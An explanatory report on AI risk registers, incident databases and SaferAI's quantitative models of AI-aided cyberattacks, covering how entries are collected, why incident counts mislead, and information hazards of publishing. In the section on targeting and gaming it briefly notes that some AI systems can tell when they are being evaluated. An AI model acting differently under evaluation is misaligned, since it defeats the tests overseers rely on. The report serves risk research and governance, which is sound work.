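# Publishing AI risk databases and quantitative risk models: benefits, misuse and governance

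## What AI risk databases contain and what it means to publish them

An AI risk database is an organised collection of information about harms from artificial intelligence, such as descriptions of possible harms or records of past ones. Researchers have also begun to publish quantitative risk models, which are explicit calculations of how often a given harm would happen and how much damage it would do. Law is one reason for the interest. Signatories of the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must estimate and model the large-scale ("systemic") risks of their most advanced systems, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them.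 Anyone who publishes a workable method now may therefore shape what regulators accept.

Safety standards usually define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also cites a three-part formulation by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981): what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. AI risk resources differ mainly in how many of these parts they cover.

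### One threat in four kinds of resource

AI-written phishing illustrates these differences. Phishing means sending messages that seem to come from a reputable source to get the recipient's passwords, money or personal data. Jackson, Raman, Newman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that it was the most common category of complaint to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, with 193,407 complaints. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and then wrote to them. Its messages had a click-through rate of 54 per cent, about the same as those written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing.

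A risk register is a structured list of things that could go wrong, with or without estimates of likelihood and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* is a register of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each entry links a risk to the paper that described it, with a quotation and a page number. The repository classifies risks by cause and subject. AI-written phishing, for example, fits the subdomain "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and a reader can find out who has warned of it but not how often it happens. Other registers also estimate likelihood, such as the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of impact against probability. Touzet and colleagues class this approach as semi-quantitative.

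An incident database holds records of harms or near-harms that have already happened. A good record of a phishing incident would give the date, the victim, the loss and the evidence that a language model wrote the message. That evidence is hard to get because the victim sees the email, not the software that wrote it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had the same trouble with incident data in general: reporting is selective, records give little detail about tools, and it is difficult to separate the AI's contribution from the human's. Bulk counts do not help much. The Anti-Phishing Working Group observed 274,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. Chatbots became widely available between those dates, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the rise they caused.

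A quantitative risk model turns estimates of frequency, probability and damage into an estimate of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, built mostly at the research organisation SaferAI. One of them, on phishing by amateurs, combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success into an expected yearly loss in dollars. Comparing the loss with and without AI gives the uplift, which is the increase in an attacker's success, volume or damage from using AI. Phishing showed the largest uplift of the nine scenarios for the AI systems of late 2025. The estimates behind that ranking came from a language model playing several cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked them for implausible values. Real experiments would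 not settle the numbers by themselves either, because a click on a phishing link does not always lead to a stolen password or a bank transfer.

An interactive scenario tool is a published model whose assumptions a user can change to see how the result changes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* sketches a Bayesian network that such a tool might use for phishing. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Here the variables include the AI's command of language, the quality of email filtering and, as the final outcome, whether an employee opens the malicious email. A user could lower the filtering quality and see the probability of that outcome rise, or set the outcome and infer its most likely cause. The network is only an illustration, and the paper predicts that finding defensible numbers for the variables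 will take the most work.

These resources build on one another. Modellers can pick scenarios from registers, take baseline frequencies from incident records and turn the finished model into an interactive tool with sliders. Mistakes in one resource carry over into the next. For example, if nobody recorded which phishing emails a language model wrote, the modeller has to guess, and users of the tool then see that guess as a default setting.

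### Openness comes in parts

The owner of a risk model can publish some parts of it and keep others secret.

| Part | In a phishing model | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Expected yearly loss, with and without AI | Compare phishing with other threats |
| Model structure | The factors and the way they connect | Notice a missing step, such as a bank's own fraud check |
| Parameters | The numbers, such as attempts per attacker per year | Dispute one number and accept the rest |
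| Source data | Complaint counts, click-rate experiments | Check whether the numbers follow from the evidence |
| Expert rationales | A specialist's reasons for an estimate | See whether two specialists disagree or merely read the question differently |
| Code | The program that combines the estimates | Rerun the calculation and look for bugs |
| Right to reuse | Permission to copy and adapt | Build a version for another country or industry |
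| Right to contribute | A channel for additions and corrections | Change the shared version and not only a private copy |

The last two rows are easy to run together. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lets anyone copy its full database, for instance, but editing a copy leaves the original as it was. Murray and colleagues show how mixed the picture can be within one project. In December 2025 they released results for all nine scenarios, an account of the structure, and one complete baseline model, for a ransomware attack, as an example. The expert rationales, the prompts, the code and an interactive viewer for the results were to follow separately. (A viewer would not be a scenario tool in the sense above unless users could alter the assumptions.)

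The main difficulty is choosing between publishing a model's structure and publishing its parameters. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that structure may often be more useful to share, since parameter values can be more sensitive and apply less well to other settings. Some favoured tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Murray and colleagues want specific numbers made public so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree. Murray is an author of both papers, and both points seem right. Two specialists can agree that losses depend on the number of attempts, how often they succeed and the damage they do, yet differ by a factor of ten on the number of attempts. A diagram of the structure would not reveal that disagreement. A cautious publisher may well withhold the numbers that critics most need.

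### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition excludes harm caused by errors in a published risk model, such as when a company wastes its security budget because an estimate of phishing losses was wrong.

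A data hazard is specific data that is dangerous to release, such as a list of the firms whose employees click on phishing links most often. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. The suggestion that one program could both research a victim and write the phishing email might be enough for a capable programmer. Risk databases raise a subtler problem, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea or fact increases the risk even though it is already known. Attackers have countless options to search through, which Bostrom calls a "vast search task", and anyone who ranks those options does part of the search for them. He adds that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. This is uncomfortable for risk modellers, because a good ranking is a large part of what they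 offer.

The size of the attention hazard presumably depends on how obscure the method was beforehand. For phishing it must be close to zero, since criminals already know about it. It would be larger for a ranked list of little-known ways to disable a water plant. Bostrom's paper does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, but he thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. He warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can draw attention to its value. He also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which gives outsiders some reason to be sceptical when insiders argue for secrecy.

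### Targeting and gaming

The unwelcome readers of a risk assessment include people who don't want to hurt anyone but work for the companies whose products are being assessed and want a better result.

Targeting is the use of published risk information to choose whom, where or how to attack. For example, a fraudster might learn from a model's parameters that small accounting firms filter their email badly, and then send them phishing emails. Gaming is a change in behaviour or in reported results that earns a better assessment without reducing the risk. Suppose that modellers infer the parameters of a phishing model from a risk indicator, a measurable quantity such as a benchmark score. A developer could train its system to refuse the benchmark's tasks but still write persuasive emails for anyone who words the request differently. The estimated risk would fall, but people would receive as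 many phishing emails as before. Unlike targeting, gaming requires only self-interest rather than hostile intent, and people can do it without thinking of themselves as cheating.

A precaution against criminal misuse can be useless against gaming by developers, and vice versa. Withholding parameters from the public keeps them from fraudsters, but a developer may already know the underlying test results because it supplied them. Keeping test questions from developers makes gaming harder but doesn't stop a criminal from using the published conclusions. Gaming is also hard to recognise, because a developer that really fixes a weakness gets the same improved score as one that trained for the test. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues convened listed gaming among the problems with benchmarks, along with under-reporting and AI systems that can tell when someone is evaluating them.

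### The claims for and against publication

Supporters of publication claim that it lets outsiders find errors, saves effort through shared work, helps defenders set better priorities, and lets the public hold developers to account. These are factual claims, and each could be true of only some resources.

Murray and colleagues argue most strongly for the claim about errors. Good evidence for it would be a correction from outside the original team that changed an entry or an estimate. Availability alone is weak evidence, because a model can be online for years without a competent reader, and few people understand both a field such as cybercrime and how AI works.

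Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) accompany their survey of unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, with an online repository that they hope will reduce duplicated work. Sharing could save considerable effort where numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. Murray and colleagues report that a single ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, in a process with at least two rounds. Sharing also has a less obvious drawback. Jackson and colleagues treat agreement between models with different assumptions as grounds for confidence, but two groups that borrow the same parameters cannot rely on their agreement in this way.

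Defenders might benefit even from poor estimates. Two models can produce very different figures for the yearly cost of phishing and still both rank better filters above staff training as a way to reduce it. Jackson and colleagues consider a shared ranking of remedies a useful signal in itself. Evidence that defenders benefit would be a security team that changed its spending after reading a model and got better results because of the change.

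Accountability requires more than publishing capability scores, which Touzet and colleagues regard as inputs to a risk model, not its output. In one arrangement they propose, developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the estimate with a risk threshold, a level that triggers a predetermined response. It is far less clear how much influence a published estimate gives the public where no such regulator exists.

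Critics of publication argue that attackers learn from it, assessed parties adapt to it, readers trust weak numbers too much, and open contribution lets in bad data.

Assessing the benefit to attackers requires knowing what they learned beyond what they already knew, and evidence of that is hard to find. Outside corrections usually leave a record with a name and a date, but a criminal who picks up a tip from a database leaves none, so a lack of known cases is less reassuring than it looks. Adaptation by developers should be somewhat easier to detect. If scores kept improving but incidents did not decline, that would at least raise the suspicion that developers were adapting to the measure.

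People who produce risk estimates share the worry that the numbers are weak. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, but readers tend to repeat a dollar figure without its caveat. Extra detail can make matters worse by creating a false sense of accuracy where data are thin, as participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop feared. Validation means checking estimates against evidence from outside the model, and no one can do this fully for catastrophes that have not happened. It is easier for phishing, which happens every day. Keeping a model private would not solve the problem, since it could mislead its few readers just as badly.

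Bad data from contributors is a danger only if the publisher accepts contributions, and a publisher can grant every other kind of access without doing so. Some bad entries would be honest mistakes. Others would be self-serving, and the workshop participants already suspected developers of highlighting good examples and leaving out failures. A rival or a prankster could also invent an incident. Editors can screen submissions, but screening causes delays and they will wrongly reject some genuine reports. Refusing all contributions also shuts out people who would have corrected the publisher's own mistakes.

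## The MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database

The MIT AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database both accept contributions from the public and have people screen them. Neither gives probabilities for the harms it lists. Counting entries is not a reliable way to estimate these probabilities, because the counts depend heavily on who recorded something and why.

### What the repository contains

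The repository opened in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three later releases, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,725 risks. Each category or subcategory in a source framework counts as one risk, so a paper with a heading for privacy risks and a subheading for leaks of sensitive information adds two.

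The team sorts the risks in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy records the kind of harm. Its seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. If a developer carelessly picked skewed training data and the resulting hiring tool turned down qualified women, the causal labels would be human, unintentional and pre-deployment, and the subdomain would be "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation".

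Most of the initiative's work carries a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows even commercial use with credit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* lists some of the users. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, drew on the repository to build a framework that connects over 100 regulations with more than 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. The non-profit Partnership on AI uses the categories to sort real incidents. The initiative also reports more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users. The Credo AI example is decent evidence that sharing saves work, because the company would otherwise have had to collect the frameworks itself. None of this shows whether sharing has reduced harm, and the initiative chose which testimonials to print.

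### How a risk gets into the repository

In their 2024 preprint *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explain how they built an earlier version of the repository, which had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for English-language documents that classify AI risks. The search and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each accept-or-reject decision and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped once they had passed certain minimum totals and found 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343 records unscreened.

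A program like this can rank a relevant paper so low that nobody reaches it. As a check, the team had chosen four key papers that the screening should find, and one was still several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different learning model, and the missing paper came up almost at once. Of the 43 documents that qualified, the database search found only 21, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts.

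Before screening began, the two screeners separately judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21, or 91 per cent. One of them later read the full texts, and a second reading of a tenth of these produced no disagreements. Five authors then copied out the risks with their descriptions and page numbers, keeping to the wording of the source. Three authors assigned the categories, with one person coding each risk and discussing it with the team where necessary. Choosing a category is harder than deciding whether to include a document. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both "Misinformation" and "Malicious actors and misuse", but the coder has to pick one. The 91 per cent figure covers only decisions about which documents to include, so it doesn't measure how often two coders would have put a risk in the same category.

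The total of 1,612 entries includes 87 that did not meet the team's own definition of a risk and 135 that gave too little information for the team to apply the causal taxonomy. The team could apply it to the remaining 1,390. Because the team wanted broad frameworks, the inclusion rules also leave out specialised work, such as a thorough study of AI-written phishing, which would cover only one category of risk.

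Outsiders can propose documents through a public form, and the team also asks for suggestions from authors whose documents it has already included. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it received 44 recommendations and accepted 22. Adding those 22 documents increased the repository from about 770 risks to 1,612, so more than half of the entries at that point came from documents recommended after the first release. This is good evidence that outside contributors improve coverage, but weaker evidence that they find errors, because adding a document is different from correcting an entry.

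### Why mentions do not measure likelihood

Exposure to toxic content accounts for 8 per cent of the risks in the 1,612-entry version and unfair discrimination for 6 per cent. However, 63 per cent of the documents mention unfair discrimination and only 33 per cent mention toxic content. Some authors evidently divide toxic content into many small categories. The imbalance is greater for risks from several AI systems interacting, which make up 3 per cent of entries but appear in only 5 per cent of documents, or about three out of 65.

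Counting how many documents mention a risk does not solve the problem either. Authors borrow from one another, and three of the most-cited frameworks in the repository have the same lead author. Documents mention some risks because they are common and others because they would be terrible, so two risks with the same count can differ greatly in how much harm they cause. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly define risk.

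### Asking experts for numbers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out which risks matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

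Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed relevant knowledge, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to estimate the harm it would do in the next five years. An expert who put 10, 10, 30, 30 and 20 points on the five levels would give the risk a mean severity of 3.4. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

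These were the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives their share of entries in the 1,612-risk version of the repository.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Share of repository entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 1% |
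| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 3% |

Competitive dynamics rank joint first, although they are among the least-mentioned subjects in the repository. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: three from the table, plus environmental harm and inequality. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

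Saeri and colleagues say that these numbers summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. That warning matters because people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The team found its results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so for an estimate of 20 per cent, a forecast as low as 2 per cent would qualify. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030, but they used a much higher threshold, around 800 million deaths in one case.

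Another problem is that the definition of catastrophe treats a $100 billion loss and a million deaths equally, so different experts may have had different outcomes in mind. During a pilot, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion each year. This left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is too large to count as severe but too small to count as catastrophic. Readers also cannot add the 24 probabilities together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

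The survey moves the register towards quantification by supplying a likelihood and a severity for each category, and the team has released all the data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the answers on an interactive chart, with comments from the experts. But the survey lacks model structure. An expert who put 20 per cent on catastrophe from cyberattacks did not have to say how many attacks there would be, who the targets would be, or how likely the attacks were to succeed. A critic can therefore disagree with the 20 per cent but has no component estimates to dispute.

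### One report's path through the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near harm as well as actual harm. Suppose a newspaper reports that a man nearly sent money to a fraudster who had cloned his daughter's voice, but a bank employee stopped him. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses a scam of this kind as an example of a near harm. It would not count if a safeguard built into the AI system had worked as designed, but here someone outside the system prevented the harm.

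A reader submits the article through a web form, giving its address, title, author, date and full text, and leaves the incident number blank if the event is new. An editor then searches for an existing record and checks that the article describes a specific event with a harm or a credible near harm. The editor also checks that AI played a real part in the event by asking whether much the same thing would probably have happened without the AI system. An article that only warned about voice cloning would be recorded as an "issue", the database's word for a harm that has not happened yet or that nobody has detected.

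If the article passes, the editor writes a neutral description, usually of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer and user of the system and the people harmed. The editors rely on words such as "reportedly" because they record public allegations and do not investigate whether each one is true.

The next week, a second newspaper covers the story, and later the man sues. Editors attach the article and the lawsuit to the same incident as further reports. If the fraudster used the same software on another family in much the same way, that would be a separate incident, which the editors call a variant. When two editors create records for the same event by mistake, they can retire one and redirect its number to the other.

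If the first newspaper later publishes a correction because the caller was a human mimic, the correction belongs with the existing incident. An editor can then reconsider AI's role and explain the development in a note. The editors treat the original article as evidence, so they leave its text unchanged. A researcher who downloaded a snapshot of the database before the correction will still have the old account. Atherton and McGregor advise checking important findings against the live site.

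Reports and incidents in the AI Incident Database are easily confused. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents and 4,406 reports, or about five reports per incident. The MIT repository's preprint describes the database as containing more than 3,000 "real-world instances" of harm or near harm, but that appears to be the number of reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. An incident rate computed from the larger number would be off by a factor of about four.

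Editors of the AI Incident Database cannot always tell what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some parents lost their children to foster care. It is unclear when the algorithm became involved or when the harm ended, and the scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. Disinformation campaigns that run for years raise a similar problem. Recommendation systems are harder still, because they may harm a whole society even if no one person can show an injury.

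### Automated classification

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that leaves much of this judgement to software. One entry, *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts*, concerns AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves. An AI system wrote the summary and an explanation of why the event is a "hazard", the OECD's term for a harm that could plausibly happen. The reasoning is sensible enough, because the underlying article described a threat, not an attack. But the title includes the word "imminent", while the explanation refers only to a plausible future risk. An editor at the AI Incident Database is supposed to remove such exaggeration.

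Automation can cover far more news than volunteers can, and publishing the machine's reasons is useful because readers can dispute them. But plausible reasons are no substitute for a measured error rate, which the OECD's entry does not include. Comparing the OECD's monitor with the AI Incident Database would not provide one either, because the two use different definitions. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises both of them and a third collection, AIAAIC, for their differing definitions.

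The MIT incident tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds labels that let users compare them by risk domain, type and severity of harm, number of people affected, or alleged developer. These labels require more detailed evidence than the original record does. For example, a news story may mention only three victims of a scam that had thousands, and no classifier could determine the true number from the text.

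*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a separate project, measured how well a language model sorts text into the MIT domains. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified risks from the MIT repository, and its labels matched the human ones 83 per cent of the time across the seven domains. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, since the categories overlap and the human label came from a single coder. The test used descriptions of risks rather than news of incidents, so the tracker's accuracy could be higher or lower.

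### What developers warn about

Rao and colleagues wanted to know whether AI developers foresee the harms that later make the news. They collected 461,181 model cards, which are documents describing AI models, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had not filled in the standard template. Overall, 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact copies of others. GPT-4o extracted the risks, and 2,863 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

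The researchers then compared all the risk mentions in the model cards (including duplicates), the 967 risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository, and the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
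| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions) and technical failures (37 per cent), which together make up about half of recorded incidents. They rarely mentioned fraud, although fraud and manipulation account for 15 per cent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use.

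This seems right for developers, because a gap between 4 and 22 per cent is hard to explain away. The case against researchers is weaker. Humans labelled the repository, but GPT-4o labelled the incidents, and in the accuracy test it put 32 risks under malicious use that the humans had put elsewhere. That could account for part of the gap between 17 and 22 per cent, depending on how many malicious uses GPT-4o missed. The sources also cover different technology. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, while 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face are language models.

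The interpretation is also a little uneven. When researchers mention a harm more often than the news does, as with socioeconomic harm, Rao and colleagues call the researchers forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and attract few reporters. When the news mentions a harm more often, they see a blind spot in the research. Press coverage could explain both differences, because reporters are more likely to cover a sudden event, such as a deepfake of a politician, than a gradual decline in the quality of office jobs.

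### From a count to a probability

A modeller who wants to know how often AI causes harm has to get from recorded incidents to something like this:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × chance that a harmful incident gets recorded

The modeller needs the middle term on the right, but the database supplies only the left-hand side. If AI use and journalists' interest in it both double, the number of records quadruples even though each use is as safe as before. Aviation has solved half of this problem by measuring use. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, adjusted for passenger miles flown. No comparable total exists for the conversations, loan decisions and car journeys that involve AI.

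An incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to AI, a journalist or lawyer writes about it, and someone submits the document to an editor who accepts it. Victims of a biased algorithm may not trace the harm to AI because they never learn why they were turned down. CSET found only two organisations that were actively collecting incidents from the public, journalists and watchdogs, so coverage depends a good deal on the interests of a few groups.

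Some harms are also much more likely than others to reach the database. If it captured nine in ten fatal crashes of self-driving cars but only one in a thousand cases in which an algorithm wrongly refused somebody welfare benefits, 90 records of each would represent 100 crashes and 90,000 refusals. A modeller who relied on the raw counts would conclude that the two were equally common. No statistical test on the 180 records would reveal the mistake, because they don't show how many cases are missing.

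The incident count mostly works as a minimum for obvious physical events, but it works less well for other incidents, since some allegations are false and some harms would have happened without AI. A public form can also attract false or machine-written submissions, a problem that operators of software vulnerability databases know well. Trends can mislead too, because the editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules and sometimes relabel old records. Part of any rise or fall may come from these editorial changes.

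Comparing developers by incident count is perhaps the most tempting misuse. A company with a billion users will have more recorded incidents than one with a thousand, and a company that reports its own failures will look worse than one that does not. If customers or regulators began to rank developers this way, the easiest way to improve would be to disclose less. Compulsory reporting would reduce the problem, although companies could still report only the harms they noticed. CSET found that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had adopted or proposed rules for compulsory reporting.

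The records establish that a kind of harm can happen, often with some detail about how. A modeller can use them to check whether a risk model is missing a scenario. To work out how often the harm happens, the modeller also needs an estimate of the chance that an incident is recorded, which has to come from another source, such as a survey of victims.

### What an attacker could learn

An attacker would learn very little from the MIT repository. Its entries are short descriptions from published papers, for instance that criminals could use AI to write cheaper and more effective malware. They name no victims and give no instructions. Bostrom's argument about attention hazards makes rankings the most worrying part of a risk assessment. The expert survey is a ranking, but its categories, such as finance as a vulnerable sector, are too broad to help anyone plan an attack.

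Incident records are more concrete. The AI Incident Database keeps the text of news stories, some of which explain how a scam worked and what nearly stopped it. A fraudster could also use the MIT tracker to look for the types of incident that had hurt the most people, which would shorten the search for a method. All this information was already public, so the databases only make it easier to find. That would most help a beginner who did not know which scams work. The AI Incident Database's "issues" call for more caution than its past incidents, because some describe weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and that the owner may not have fixed.

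The AI Model Risk Catalog is probably the most useful of these resources to someone choosing a model to misuse, because it ties warnings to particular models. For example, one developer of a text-to-video model listed as a risk that it "outputs realistic faces". A scammer could use that warning to pick the model, but could also learn the same thing by trying it for a few minutes.

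## SaferAI's nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks

Unlike the MIT survey, SaferAI's models calculate harm from estimates of separate factors, such as the number of attackers and how often they succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, and a companion paper by Murray and colleagues applies it to cybercrime in the nine models. Jackson and colleagues present the procedure as one of two approaches to modelling AI risk. The other uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds.

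### Four factors and six steps

The method treats the yearly damage from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten companies a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. Then suppose the gangs start using an AI system that lets each of them attack 15 companies a year and raises their success rate to 8 per cent. The expected damage becomes 100 × 15 × 0.08 × $200,000, or $24 million a year. The extra attacks multiply the damage by 1.5, and the higher success rate multiplies it by 1.6. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and an increase in their success rate "efficacy uplift".

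Building such a model takes six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main dangers.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the probability of success into the stages of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, that reflect how capable an AI system is.
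5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". In the models, each stage either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is found by multiplying the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker passed the earlier ones. For a ransomware gang without AI, the best guesses include 60 per cent for initial access, 50 per cent for execution (running malicious code), 70 per cent for privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights), 65 per cent for lateral movement (reaching other machines) and 80 per cent for impact (here, encrypting the victim's files). Those five multiply to about 11 per cent, and several easier stages bring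 the total down to 6.4 per cent.

This simplifies real attacks, in which an intruder can partly succeed, for example by getting in but leaving traces that make a later stage harder. Murray and colleagues accept the simplification because a more detailed model would need far more estimates than experts could supply.

### The nine scenarios

The team sorted possible attacks by attacker, target and method. It classified attackers using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

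| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small or medium company, regional bank | Phishing to redirect invoice payments |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium organisation with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium company | Phishing to steal passwords for resale |
| Gang of about ten | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flooding a service with traffic |
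| Gang of about ten | Small or medium company | Ransomware |
| Gang of about ten | Large company | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Smaller electricity utility | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Large electricity utility | Sabotage |
| Top unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The two ransomware models form a pair, as do the two sabotage models, so that the team could look for signs that AI lets attackers move on to bigger and better-defended victims. All nine models express harm in dollars, even though an attack on a power grid could also kill people.

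Murray and colleagues preferred scenarios that had often happened before and dropped unrealistic ones. They also included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so a finding that AI increases risk in most of the nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### Where the baseline numbers come from

The team has published one complete baseline model, of a gang that breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copies their data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Even estimating the number of such gangs takes a good deal of guesswork. The team started from about 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from larger groups. It assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size and that 40 per cent of those gangs attacked companies in the 75-to-250 range. Of those, it assumed that 40 per cent both stole and encrypted data, and that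 29 per cent of that group got in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about ten gangs worldwide.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts experts on cyberattacks, who can draw on decades of incident data, with experts on biological attacks, who cannot. The cyberattack data do exist, but most of them describe victims and software flaws. Figures on failed attacks, or on how many attempts a gang makes, are rare even in cybersecurity.

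The team estimated that each gang makes about 200 attempts a year and that a successful attack costs the victim about $815,000: $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, averaged over all victims, including those who don't pay. Multiplying 10 gangs by 200 attempts, a 6.4 per cent success rate and roughly $0.8 million gives $102 million a year in losses.

### Turning a benchmark score into a crime rate

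Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to represent the abilities of the attackers' AI system. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. It has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team had language models rank the tasks and a human expert check part of the ranking. The experts then answered questions such as how likely a gang would be to gain initial access if it had an AI system that could do every task up to a particular one in the ranking.

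AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench at the time solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, with 1 being the easiest. The team added up these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from 1 upwards for as long as the total stayed below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the model treats this system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The team more or less admits that this is a simplification made for convenience.

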